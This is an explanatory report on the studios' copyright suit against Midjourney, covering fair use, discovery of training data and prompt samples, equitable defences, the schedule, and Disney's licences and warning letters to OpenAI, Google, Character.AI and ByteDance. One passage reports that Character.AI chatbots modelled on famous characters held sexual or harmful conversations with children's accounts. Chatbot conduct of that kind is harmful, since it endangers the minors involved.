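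Commentary on something other than the copied work has a weaker claim to fair use. If a user puts a senator in Darth Vader's armour to attack the senator's voting record, the picture uses Vader's menace but doesn't comment on *Star Wars*. Lawyers call this satire, and it needs a stronger justification for using someone else's character. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair-use defence for a book that told the story of O.J. Simpson's murder trial in the style of Dr. Seuss, because the book did not ridicule Dr. Seuss. In 2020 it rejected another for a book that mixed Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek*. A picture with a political message might still qualify, especially if the character is relevant to the message, and viewers are unlikely to mistake it for Disney merchandise.

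Most fan art celebrates a character without criticizing it. A parent who makes a picture of Elsa for a child's bedroom has no commercial motive, and one private picture does Disney little harm. But the Supreme Court requires judges to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and Disney sells posters of Elsa. In 2017, a Los Angeles judge rejected a fair use defense by the makers of a *Star Trek* fan film, who intended to release it free but had raised more than $1 million from supporters. Studios often tolerate fan art, which doesn't make it lawful but may explain why courts have decided so few cases about a single drawing that nobody sold.

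Midjourney's defence also depends on whether the user or Midjourney makes the picture. If the user makes it, the user's purpose counts, and if the use is fair, there is no infringement for which Midjourney could be secondarily liable. If Midjourney makes it, the relevant use is by a company that charges a monthly fee. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), which the Copyright Alliance cites, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that a copy shop could not rely on its student customers' non-commercial purpose when it sold them photocopied course readings. That decision doesn't bind a Californian judge, but it is easy to compare Midjourney to the copy shop. The parent's picture of Elsa may be non-commercial for the parent and commercial for Midjourney.

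Displaying the picture on the Explore page is another use. A user might post the insurance joke to make fun of Batman, and people viewing the page would still see the joke. But Midjourney displays the picture to show people what the service can do, which is harder to call parody.

A few parodies that qualify as fair use would not remove a character from the suits, because copyright law awards statutory damages per work infringed, not per picture. Even if Midjourney persuaded a court that a hundred pictures of Shrek were fair use, it could still be liable for infringing *Shrek* because of one plain portrait that somebody used as a poster.

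## Evidence exchanged in the Midjourney case

The studios need Midjourney's records of its training data, its subscribers' prompts and the resulting outputs to prove most of their case, and they are now gaining access to them through discovery. Midjourney can also demand records from the studios, and it has spent much of 2026 trying to find out how they use AI.

Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin handles these disputes. Magistrate judges assist the district judge, in this case Judge Kronstadt, who can review their orders.

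In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*, Midjourney described itself as a company of a few dozen people facing three media groups with thousands of employees each. The federal rules would let the twelve plaintiffs send Midjourney up to 300 written questions. The studios offered to limit themselves to 75, and Midjourney proposed 40. The two sides agreed more easily on depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath. Midjourney may depose 20 witnesses from the studios' side, and the studios may depose ten from Midjourney's. Each side may also depose five outside witnesses.

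### The order on training data

On 29 September 2026 Judge Richlin approved an agreement under which Midjourney will give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must first list every place it stores these datasets and confirm in writing that the list is complete. It must then copy everything into Google Cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. The two sides split the cost.

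Midjourney must also supply an inventory and a declaration, made by a named person under penalty of perjury, that it has left nothing out. The studios may depose that person. They need this kind of assurance because an outsider could hardly notice a folder missing from a collection of billions of pictures. In return, complying with these terms will satisfy Midjourney's duty to produce the datasets.

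The order follows from Midjourney's decision in November 2025 to answer written questions by handing over its business records. Rule 33(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this if the studios could find the answers in the records about as easily as Midjourney could. The studios' experts will therefore have to search the records.

The copy includes captions, metadata and any embedding vectors that Midjourney has kept. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that summarizes what a picture shows, and similar pictures have similar vectors. Experts could therefore take a known still of Shrek and search for pictures with similar vectors, including those whose captions don't name him.

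This evidence lets the studios count the pictures of each character and see whether they are film frames, posters or fan art. The captions should show whether Midjourney trained its models to connect the word "Yoda" with pictures of him. The studios can compare versions to test their allegation that Midjourney used their works again for each major model. They can also check whether Midjourney continued after they complained, since version 8 came out after the first suit. If the metadata records where each file came from, it may show whether Midjourney used pirate sites, a subject the studios listed for discovery in October 2025.

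The datasets very likely contain depictions of Darth Vader, but the studios benefit mainly from the details, because they have to prove that Midjourney copied particular works they own. The files will not settle whether the copying was fair use. The order excludes versions 1 to 3 and, apparently, any files that Midjourney downloaded but discarded before training.

Other plaintiffs have obtained less evidence from Midjourney. In the visual artists' suit in San Francisco, the artists called its full datasets "among the most crucial evidence in this case", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025). Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros let Midjourney produce only the data it had obtained from LAION, a non-profit that publishes links to captioned pictures on the web. Bloomberg Law's *Midjourney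 May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI* (2025) reported that she considered the rest irrelevant to the artists' claims and too burdensome to produce. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) says that five months earlier, a judge in the same court had ordered OpenAI to give authors' lawyers a dataset it had used to train GPT-4. The amount of data a plaintiff gets seems to depend on how it has framed its claims, and the studios have not tied theirs to a particular dataset.

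### Tens of millions of prompts

Judge Richlin wrote in June 2026 that the case involves "tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with Plaintiffs' copyrighted works". Nobody can look at that many results one by one, so the two sides agreed to use samples.

In the podcast episode *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, the discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger explains the two August 2026 orders that set out the sampling method. The parties drew up a list of keywords for each character or group of characters. Midjourney searches its database for those words and takes a random sample of 385 matching "jobs". A job is one prompt and the pictures or clips it produced. Midjourney takes one sample from public jobs and another from those that subscribers made in "stealth mode", its private setting.

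The figure of 385 comes from a standard formula. Estimating a share to within five percentage points, 19 times out of 20, requires a sample of at most 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or about 385 items, however large the total. If 270 of the 385 Batman jobs really show Batman, the true share is probably between 65% and 75%.

The method is much rougher for rare results. If only eight of the 385 showed the character, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 4%, or 9,000 to 40,000 out of a million jobs.

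Midjourney cannot choose a sample that favors it. Its software uses a public formula to turn each job's identification number into a scrambled code, then selects the 385 jobs with the lowest codes. Midjourney must also give the studios the identification number and code of every job that matched the keywords, so they can repeat the selection and see how many jobs matched. The news publishers suing OpenAI obtained 20 million ChatGPT logs, but Twigger points out that they cannot check how OpenAI chose them.

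Experts may use the samples to estimate how many prompts produced each character. Midjourney agreed not to call the samples unrepresentative, but it can still deny that any of the pictures infringe.

The keywords probably miss some of the studios' best evidence, such as pictures of Spider-Man generated from prompts that do not name him, like "superhero fight scene".

For each sampled job, Midjourney must also disclose whether its systems flagged, moderated or hid the result, and which earlier job the sampled job came from. If Midjourney's software had flagged thousands of pictures of Elsa as protected but let them through, the studios would have strong evidence that the company could have blocked them.

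### The studios' own use of AI

Midjourney asked the studios for documents about their development and use of AI image and video tools, and about their policies on such tools. It also asked for every prompt that the studios or their agents had typed into Midjourney while preparing the complaints, together with the results.

The studios replied that their in-house AI was irrelevant to any claim or defence, and that Midjourney was trying to distract from its own conduct. The law firm McKool Smith, which tracks the AI suits, tended to agree. The studios said they would hand over the prompts behind the pictures in the complaints but claimed privilege for prompts they had tried and not used.

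On 15 June 2026, Judge Richlin gave Midjourney a small part of what it wanted. The table follows law professor Rebecca Tushnet's account of his order, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026).

| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| The studios' approvals of AI-generated pictures or video for consumers that feature the works in the suit | Studios must produce enough to show them |
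| Training, or plans to train, AI to make such pictures or video, including data sources | Studios must produce enough to show it |
| AI that is not intended for consumers | Refused |
| Prompts behind the pictures in the complaints, and the other results from those prompts | Studios had agreed to produce them |
| Prompts the studios tried but did not use | Refused as privileged |

Midjourney argued that if the studios used the same technology, this would be "a powerful concession" that such models create something new and useful. Judge Richlin was not persuaded. Following rulings in the New York suits against OpenAI, he held that the purpose factor in fair use concerns what the defendant did with the plaintiff's work. This seems right, since Disney could find image generators useful and still object to how Midjourney built one. But he accepted that some of the documents might help show the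 market for the studios' works, industry customs, or unclean hands.

On 29 June Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to review the discovery order. It argued that if the studios scrape the internet and train on other people's works, that is "powerful evidence that the relevant industry considers such conduct to be fair use" (quoted in Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). It also objected that nothing justified separating public-facing AI from internal AI, according to Mealey's *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026). The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called Midjourney's requests a "fishing expedition". He added in a filing that the studios did not want to stop AI technology or close Midjourney, only to end its use of their films and characters (quoted in Videomaker, *Midjourney says studios train their own AI on copyrighted work*).

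Midjourney's argument about internal tools has some merit. A studio that scraped a million pictures by other people to train a storyboarding tool would have copied them much as Midjourney did, even if the storyboards stayed inside the studio. A tool trained only on Disney's own films would not support the argument, because Disney needs no permission to copy them. Even evidence of scraping might not help Midjourney much. The Ninth Circuit wrote in 2006 that custom can help show a use is fair, but Judge Richlin regarded the remark as non-binding and noted that courts consistently reject the defense that everyone else is doing the same thing.

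A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's discovery order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. At the hearing on 17 August, Judge Kronstadt nonetheless questioned the limits on the studios' disclosures. According to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026), he suggested that the studios' own use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets and so to fair use. No ruling has been reported, so Judge Richlin's limits appear to stand for now.

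### The prompts that the studios did not use

Judge Richlin treated the unused prompts as work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Choosing which prompts to try and which results to leave out reveals what the lawyers were thinking. Midjourney argued that the studios had given up this protection by typing the prompts into Midjourney, whose terms make prompts public by default. A party that shows work product to its opponent normally does lose the protection, but Judge Richlin answered that investigating a company before suing it is an ordinary part of litigation.

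Midjourney wanted the prompts partly to see how many attempts the studios needed to generate their characters. Getting Yoda on the first attempt would look very different from getting him on the two hundredth. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* (2026) notes that the magistrate judge in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic had found the number of attempts relevant. Tushnet also has doubts about the Midjourney ruling, because it hinders efforts to find out how well a model's safeguards work.

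The ruling may hurt Midjourney less than it seems to. Midjourney's own servers received the prompts, and Judge Richlin left the company free to investigate them. Once the studios disclose the prompts they used, Midjourney can look for the accounts that sent them and read those accounts' other prompts. The subscriber samples should also be better evidence than the lawyers' failed attempts, because they will show how often ordinary requests for Yoda produce him.

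### Unclean hands, estoppel and acquiescence

Midjourney argues that the studios' dealings with AI bar some or all of their claims, regardless of how the court rules on fair use. It relies on estoppel, acquiescence and unclean hands, the rule against plaintiffs who have behaved badly in the matter.

Estoppel stops an owner from enforcing a right after misleading the defendant into thinking the owner would not enforce it. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant in a copyright case must show that the owner knew of the infringement and acted as though it accepted the infringement, and that the defendant did not know the truth and was harmed by relying on the owner's conduct. Acquiescence is consent signalled by the owner's words or conduct. Midjourney also pleads waiver, the deliberate surrender of a known right.

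Midjourney says dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses, and it quotes Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, calling AI "an invaluable tool for artists", according to Graphic Policy. It also wants testimony from visual-effects companies and other licensees that have used its service, and it expects former studio employees to know more.

Dozens of subscribers is a small number for companies of that size. An email address shows who opened an account, but not what they made or whether anyone senior approved. An animator who uses Midjourney has no authority to give away Disney's rights in *Frozen*. Even if a studio head had approved the subscription, that would not mean the studio had agreed to how Midjourney built its service.

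The timing also weakens Midjourney's estoppel defense. Midjourney had no customers when it trained its first model, so it cannot have relied on the studios' use of its service then. After Disney and Universal wrote to complain, it could hardly have believed that they consented. The defense is strongest for the period in between, but Midjourney would need evidence that studio executives knew how it trained its models, encouraged staff to use them anyway, and led Midjourney to continue.

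Midjourney might do slightly better with a narrower argument about licences. Its terms give it broad rights to reuse what subscribers submit. If a studio employee with the necessary authority uploaded a still of Buzz Lightyear, Midjourney could claim permission to use that still. This defence would not cover the thousands of other pictures that Midjourney had collected elsewhere.

Midjourney accuses the studios of "unlicensed download and copying of millions of images". Even if it can prove this, an unclean hands defence requires serious misconduct that directly relates to the suit and injured the defendant personally. If Universal scraped an illustrator's portfolio, for example, it would have injured the illustrator rather than Midjourney. Judge Richlin doubted that the documents could establish the defence, but gave the defence as one reason for allowing limited discovery.

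Avery Williams reports in McKool Smith's *AI Litigation Tracker* that publishers suing Meta have asked the court to strike this defence from Meta's answer, the first such challenge among the suits he follows. He expects other plaintiffs to try the same if the publishers succeed.

The studios' conduct is more likely to matter as evidence about the market for training licences. The studios will want to show that AI companies can buy licences for training material. If a studio had scraped pictures because nobody was selling suitable licences, Midjourney could use that to argue that no such market exists. Records of a studio paying for its training data would help the studios. Midjourney can argue that there is no market without showing that anyone behaved badly, which is probably why Judge Kronstadt asked about licensing.

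### The schedule

In October 2025 the studios and Midjourney proposed timetables that ended about three months apart. They had come closer in negotiations, when the studios offered to end fact discovery on 14 September 2026 and Midjourney offered 9 October. Their proposed dates for final motions were four weeks apart in early 2027. When they failed to agree, each side returned to its first proposal.

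| Step | Studios' proposal | Midjourney's proposal | Date the court is reported to have set |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of fact discovery | 17 August 2026 | 9 November 2026 | None |
| First expert reports | 14 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 | None |
| Rebuttal expert reports | 12 October 2026 | 19 January 2027 | None |
| End of expert discovery | 23 November 2026 | 1 March 2027 | None |
| Last motions | 21 December 2026 | 29 March 2027 | None |
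| Mediation | 25 January 2027 | 25 January 2027, or earlier | 19 August 2026 |

The studios and Midjourney also disagreed about changes to the complaint. The chart in their *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* gives 26 January 2026 as the agreed deadline for adding parties and amending pleadings, but the text limits the agreement to new parties. The studios wanted to add infringed works until three months before fact discovery ended, because only Midjourney's records could reveal many of them. Midjourney objected that it would have too little time to investigate who owned each new work.

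Judge Kronstadt moved mediation forward by five months. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025) gives the deadline as 19 August 2026, and Graphic Policy adds that the parties had to report by 21 August and return to court on 31 August. The parties chose Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge from the same court, as mediator. They were still negotiating over training data in late September, so if the mediation took place on time, it did not end the case.

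No trial date or formal extension is public, but the studios' original timetable looks impossible to keep. It called for their first expert reports two weeks before Judge Richlin approved the transfer of the training data. Their experts now have several generations of training data to search, and both sides plan to ask for summary judgment on at least part of the case. A trial, which both sides expect to take 14 court days, is therefore unlikely before well into 2027.

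## Which AI companies the studios license, warn or sue

On 10 December 2025 Disney's lawyers wrote to Google, accusing it of copying Disney's films and characters on a massive scale to build and run its AI services. The next day Disney announced that it would license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI, one of Google's main rivals, and invest $1 billion in the company. Disney was already suing Midjourney and MiniMax.

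A copyright owner may legally license one company and sue another for using the same work without permission. Midjourney is interested in how the studios choose between the two because it wants to show that they profit from the technology they are suing over.

### Three kinds of permission

Studios grant different things in their agreements with AI companies, though people tend to call all of these agreements licences. A studio may let an AI company's users generate the studio's characters, or let the company train a model on the studio's library. It may also just buy AI software for its own artists, in which case it may grant the company nothing.

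The studios make separate claims about training and outputs, and permission for one would not cover the other. Permission to generate Yoda, for example, would resolve only the claim about outputs. Several of the agreements below grant more than one kind of permission.

### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

The agreement concerned Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. The Walt Disney Company and OpenAI (2025) said that for three years Sora's users would be able to make videos with characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. ChatGPT's image generator would be able to depict the same characters. Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos, and Disney would use OpenAI's software in new products and give ChatGPT to its employees. Disney would also buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and receive warrants,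 which are rights to buy more shares on agreed terms.

The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. It covered "animated, masked and creature characters", a description that fits Darth Vader, the Stormtroopers and Yoda. Han Solo, Princess Leia and Iron Man were included only in animated or illustrated versions, so a user could not ask for a Han Solo with Harrison Ford's face. These terms let Disney license what it could clearly claim as its own and avoid the conflict between a character's copyright and an actor's right of publicity.

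The safeguards were less specific. OpenAI promised age-appropriate policies and "other reasonable controls". The two companies also committed to preventing illegal or harmful content, respecting copyright owners' rights in outputs, and letting people control the use of their voice and likeness. They did not explain how OpenAI would stop someone from putting Elsa in a violent scene, or which company would decide what counted as harmful.

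Neither Disney nor OpenAI mentioned training in announcing their agreement. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI had gained the right to "ingest" the characters, but the announcements don't go that far. Sora could already generate famous characters without a licence. When OpenAI launched the second version at the end of September 2025, it at first expected copyright owners to object if they didn't want their characters used, and users were soon making videos of them. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group for the major studios, protested. OpenAI promised owners more control, and two months later it had an agreement with Disney.

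The agreement would have made future videos of Yoda lawful without settling whether it was lawful to train the model on images of him. In the Midjourney case, the studios therefore can't present it as a sale of training rights, nor can Midjourney use it to prove that Disney accepts training on pictures from the web.

Disney was to pay the $1 billion to OpenAI in exchange for shares, so the sum was not the price of the characters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants and involved no cash licence fee. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Fortune that it amounted to a kind of revenue-sharing, since OpenAI had not yet worked out how to make money from the service. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that companies sometimes use shares to bridge the gap when they can't agree on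 the price of a licence. This arrangement makes it very hard to work out what a licence to generate characters such as Yoda is worth.

### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026, a little over three months after the announcement, OpenAI said it was closing Sora. According to AP (2026), Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" and would keep working with other AI platforms. OpenAI confirmed to the press that the two companies were ending their partnership. Ropes & Gray cites reports that Disney had as little as 30 minutes' notice.

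Disney never paid the $1 billion. Ropes & Gray report that no money had changed hands and that the companies had not signed the definitive agreements that the December announcement required for the deal to go ahead. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* also describes the deal as never finalized. The companies had expected Sora and ChatGPT to start generating the characters in early 2026, but there is no sign that users ever got this feature.

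The plan seems to have failed because video generation cost too much, and copyright had little to do with it. Ropes & Gray cite an estimate that Sora cost about $15 million a day to run, while 11.7 million downloads had brought in about $2.14 million in total. If the estimate is right, all of that revenue would have covered about three and a half hours of Sora's costs. OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on coding tools, business customers and robotics. Disney's willingness to license its characters helps the studios argue that a market exists, but a licence that nobody paid for or used is weak evidence of its value.

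In August 2026 Disney returned to part of the idea in a deal with TikTok. CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars* reported that TikTok's users would be able to make short videos that draw on Disney's films and programmes. Lang (2026), in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*, reported that some of the videos will appear on Disney+. It is unclear whether users may generate the characters with AI. Permission to put Buzz Lightyear in a home-made video would not normally allow a company to supply new pictures of him.

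### Training models for a studio's own use

In September 2024 Lionsgate, a smaller studio that makes the *John Wick* and *Hunger Games* films, signed the best-known agreement about training. It let the New York company Runway train a custom video model on Lionsgate's library of more than 20,000 films and programmes. The model was for Lionsgate's own filmmakers to use for storyboards, backgrounds and effects. Michael Burns, the studio's vice chairman, expected it to save millions of dollars.

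A year later the trade publication TheWrap reported that the project had run into problems. Its sources said that Lionsgate's library was too small to produce the model the studio wanted, and that nobody was sure which rights the studio needed from people such as the films' actors. Lionsgate replied that it was pleased with the partnership and that its AI work was going to plan.

If TheWrap's sources were right, Lionsgate's experience with Runway gives some support to Midjourney's argument that a good model needs far more material than any one studio owns. A model adapted to Lionsgate's films would still depend on a general model trained on other people's pictures. In July 2024, two months before Lionsgate and Runway made their agreement, 404 Media published a leaked Runway spreadsheet that listed YouTube channels, including Disney's and Netflix's, as apparent sources of training material.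 Lionsgate still signed the agreement, and no major studio is known to have sued Runway.

Disney now has a similar arrangement with Adobe, the maker of Photoshop. Adobe (2026) announced a multi-year alliance on 9 November, centred on Firefly Foundry, a service that builds private AI models for individual customers. Disney's models are customized with its own characters, settings and visual styles. Its theme-park designers are already experimenting with one that turns a rough sketch into finished concept art. Adobe also plans models for visual effects and other post-production work at Disney's film studios, and will work with ESPN on sports highlights and documentaries.

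Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, describes the models as proprietary and "tailored" to Disney's properties. Disney is letting a supplier use its works to make a tool for Disney, much as it might send drawings to an outside effects company. Ordinary Adobe customers get no right to generate Elsa. The arrangement also falls largely outside the limited disclosure Judge Richlin ordered in June, because he excluded AI not intended for consumers. A model for theme-park concept art would probably be exempt, but the Sora agreement, which promised videos on Disney+, would not.

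Other companies have mostly adopted AI tools without licensing their libraries to outsiders. Netflix told investors in July 2025 that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and in March 2026 it bought InterPositive, an AI film-making company founded by the actor Ben Affleck. AMC Networks, a cable television group, arranged to use Runway's tools to make marketing images and plan programmes before filming.

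| Agreement | Public may generate characters | Company may train on the works | Studio uses the company's tools | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionsgate and Runway, September 2024 | No | Yes, for Lionsgate's custom model | Yes | Reported difficulties, which Lionsgate disputes |
| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 | Yes, more than 200 | Not mentioned | Yes | Ended in March 2026 without final contracts |
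| Disney and TikTok, August 2026 | Fan-made videos; AI use unclear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Announced |
| Disney and Adobe, November 2026 | No | Yes, for Disney's private models | Yes | In experimental use by theme-park designers |

### Disney's letters to Character.AI and Google

The studios have also settled, or at least calmed, some disputes with a letter. In September 2025 Disney wrote to Character.AI, a Californian company whose users create and talk to chatbots, some of which imitated Disney's characters. Child-safety groups had reported that the company's bots, including some based on famous characters, held sexual or otherwise harmful conversations with accounts registered to children. Disney therefore complained about damage to its reputation as well as infringement. Character.AI said that users had created the characters, and it removed the ones Disney had identified.

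This case was easy to resolve because the company can find a chatbot called Elsa by name and delete its page. The problem is harder to fix in an image generator, which can draw Elsa again for the next person who asks.

Disney's December letter to Google covered the Gemini assistant and Google's image and video generators. In it, Disney made much the same accusations as in the suits against Midjourney and MiniMax, including the comparison to a vending machine, and said it had been raising its concerns for months. Google answered that it had a long and mutually beneficial relationship with Disney, that it trained on public data from the open web, and that it gave copyright owners tools to control their material. Within days, Google's YouTube took down dozens of AI-generated videos of Disney characters. In January 2026, the trade site Deadline found that Gemini was refusing requests for Disney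 characters it had previously drawn.

Google's response dealt with outputs and conceded nothing about training. Disney has not publicly taken the matter further.

### Seedance 2.0

The largest dispute outside the courts began on 12 February 2026, when ByteDance, the Chinese creator of TikTok, released the video generator Seedance 2.0. It was at first available only in China, SHOOTonline reported, but its videos spread worldwide. ArcaMax traces the backlash to a realistic clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting. Rhett Reese, co-writer of the *Deadpool* films, wrote in response that it was "likely over for us".

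Disney sent ByteDance a letter the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it accused the company of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters" and called this a "virtual smash-and-grab". The phrase "pirated library" suggests that the model itself contains copies, a contested theory that the studios also plead against Midjourney and MiniMax.

Within a week, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures had sent letters too, and on 20 February the MPA sent one on behalf of its members. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that this was the association's first such letter to a major AI company. ByteDance had already promised to strengthen its safeguards, but European IP Helpdesk (2026) notes that the company did not say what it would change. The MPA wanted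 the specific steps in writing by 27 February.

US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, told ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0 and dismissed its promises as a "delay tactic", according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* from Blackburn's office.

ByteDance reportedly suspended the model's worldwide release, according to IIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, but it did not withdraw the model. It later launched newer versions that it said had stronger protections. On 17 August it signed an agreement with the MPA, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). The agreement covers Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream, including their use through TikTok, the video editor CapCut or the AI service Dreamina. TechNode's *ByteDance adds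 AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) also reported new safeguards on Seedance that week.

The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records shared aims but often does not bind either side to them. It has eased the dispute, at least for now. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) quotes both sides on the importance of "guardrails" but mentions no licence, payment or promise by the studios not to sue. ByteDance promised better filters, but there is no public standard for judging whether they work, such as how often a request for Darth Vader still produces him.

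No announcement so far addresses how ByteDance trained its models, which others are challenging in court. In October, the company failed to end a lawsuit that accuses it of taking YouTube videos to train generators such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

The next table compares ByteDance with the other companies whose generators or chatbots have produced the studios' characters.

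| Company | Studios' first public or reported objection | What the company changed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Letters from Disney and Universal before the suit | Blocked some animations for about two months | Sued in June and September 2025 |
| MiniMax | Letter of 27 August 2025 | Nothing, by the studios' account | Sued in September 2025 |
| Character.AI | Disney's letter of September 2025 | Removed chatbots that Disney identified | No studio suit reported |
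| OpenAI | MPA statement of October 2025 | Gave copyright owners more control over Sora | Disney licence announced, then abandoned |
| Google | Disney's letter of December 2025 | Removed videos and blocked some prompts | No studio suit reported |
| ByteDance | Letters of February 2026 | Added safeguards in newer models | Memorandum with the MPA |

### Why some companies end up in court

Disney says it works with companies that respect its rights. In its statement on Sora's closure, it said it would keep looking for AI platforms that "respect IP and the rights of creators". Sag told Fortune that an AI company must either filter prompts and outputs aggressively, so that it doesn't show Darth Vader by accident, or get permission to show him.

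Whether the studios sue a company seems to depend partly on how it responds to complaints. Google, Character.AI and ByteDance all restricted their services after a complaint, and no studio is known to have sued them. According to the studios, Midjourney and MiniMax did not act on requests for protective measures. Midjourney briefly tried blocking animations, but only after the first suit.

However, the studios sued MiniMax 20 days after writing to it, while ByteDance had six months to reach an agreement. Given until the following spring, MiniMax might have built a filter too. OpenAI is also a poor example of respect for copyright, since it launched the new Sora first and offered owners proper control only after they protested. The studios seem to care more about whether a company will filter once someone complains than about whether it behaved well beforehand.

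Filtering also doesn't resolve the claim that training on the studios' work infringes copyright. Google told Disney that it trains on the open web, which is essentially Midjourney's defence, and Disney has not pursued the matter so far. Disney may care mostly about what the public sees. It may also be waiting for a ruling against Midjourney that it could use against Google, a much richer opponent. Copyright claims generally expire after three years, so Disney can wait a while, but not indefinitely.

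A company's size probably affects how long the studios are prepared to negotiate, but not whether they object. Google, OpenAI and ByteDance are vastly larger than Midjourney or MiniMax and can pay for years of litigation, yet the studios threatened Google and ByteDance publicly. Small companies are not always sued either. Character.AI is small, and Disney went no further than a letter once the company had removed the chatbots.

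A company's nationality explains less about how the studios treat it than coverage of Seedance might suggest. Axios wrote that Chinese models are made with less regard for American copyright, and the senators presented compliance as a condition of doing business with "democratic, free market economies". But the studios sued Midjourney, an American company, before they sued MiniMax, and the MPA made an agreement with ByteDance, a Chinese company.

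A company's interests in the United States are a better guide to how the studios treat it than its nationality. The Decoder warned in February that enforcing copyright against a Chinese company "may be nearly impossible". That is less true of ByteDance than of a company with no American business to lose. ByteDance kept a minority stake in TikTok's US business, a joint venture that is majority American-owned and serves more than 200 million people, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, used to be the top lawyer at Warner Bros. The company therefore had good reasons to want an agreement with Hollywood, and people who knew how to negotiate one. Judge Blumenfeld's decision in May to keep SXJT, a Shanghai company, in the MiniMax case may have added to the pressure, though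 neither ByteDance nor the MPA has said so.

Bargaining position probably best explains who gets a licence, as opposed to who avoids a lawsuit. OpenAI could offer Disney shares in one of the world's most valuable private companies, software for its staff and a huge audience. Midjourney could offer much less. OpenAI also wanted something its competitors lacked, and Disney's Bob Iger told CNBC that it would have the characters exclusively for about the first year. During that year, each unlicensed Darth Vader generated by Google's tools would have made OpenAI's licence less valuable, which gave Disney another reason to write to Google when it did.

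An individual author or illustrator lacks Disney's bargaining power. Brooklyn Law School points out that the OpenAI licence would have reduced Disney's exposure only on OpenAI's own services, and that copyright owners without Disney's leverage could not secure a comparable agreement. Leverage also matters for filters. A company that blocks Elsa after receiving a letter from Disney may not reply to the same letter from an independent cartoonist.

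All of these explanations are based on a handful of companies, and mostly on Disney's behaviour, so a single new lawsuit could change the pattern. For now, the most plausible explanation is that an AI company avoids being sued by restricting the studios' characters when the studios complain, and gets a licence if it also has something they want.

### What actors and writers object to

Hollywood's unions sided with the studios over Seedance. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, condemned "blatant infringement" and the unauthorized use of its members' voices and likenesses, according to SpaceDaily. So did the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups. Disney can object to a generated Iron Man, but the rights to Tom Cruise's likeness belong to him, and a filter that blocks every character in Disney's catalogue would not protect it.

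OpenAI had faced the same problem with Sora. AP reports that OpenAI restricted videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and other public figures only after protests from families and an actors' union. *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston also complained about videos of himself, and in October 2025 he, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI jointly announced stronger protections.

The Disney agreement excluded actors' faces and voices, which met their most obvious objection. SAG-AFTRA said that both companies had given it assurances and that it would watch how they carried out the deal. Actors who voice animated characters still had reason to worry, because a Sora video of Woody from *Toy Story* would not have used Tom Hanks's voice but might have used the expressions and gestures that animators developed from his performance.

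The Writers Guild of America was much more hostile, saying the agreement appeared to sanction OpenAI's theft of its members' work and gave away the value of that work to OpenAI. The guild had been urging the studios since 2024 to sue AI companies for training on films and programmes. In its view, Disney was proposing to invest in a company that had already taken the material, instead of suing it. This criticism has some force because the announcements do not mention past training. But the guild was assuming that OpenAI's training was unlawful, which no court had decided.

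The writers can't easily bring that claim themselves. Under US law, a script written for a studio is usually a "work made for hire", so the studio is its legal author and owns the copyright. If Disney licenses a character, the person who invented it normally has no veto, and gets a share of the money only if a contract provides for one. Under the Writers Guild's 2023 agreement with the studios, which ended a strike of nearly five months, AI can't be credited as a writer and a studio can't make writers use it. The agreement did not settle whether studios may let others train AI on scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to argue that they may not.

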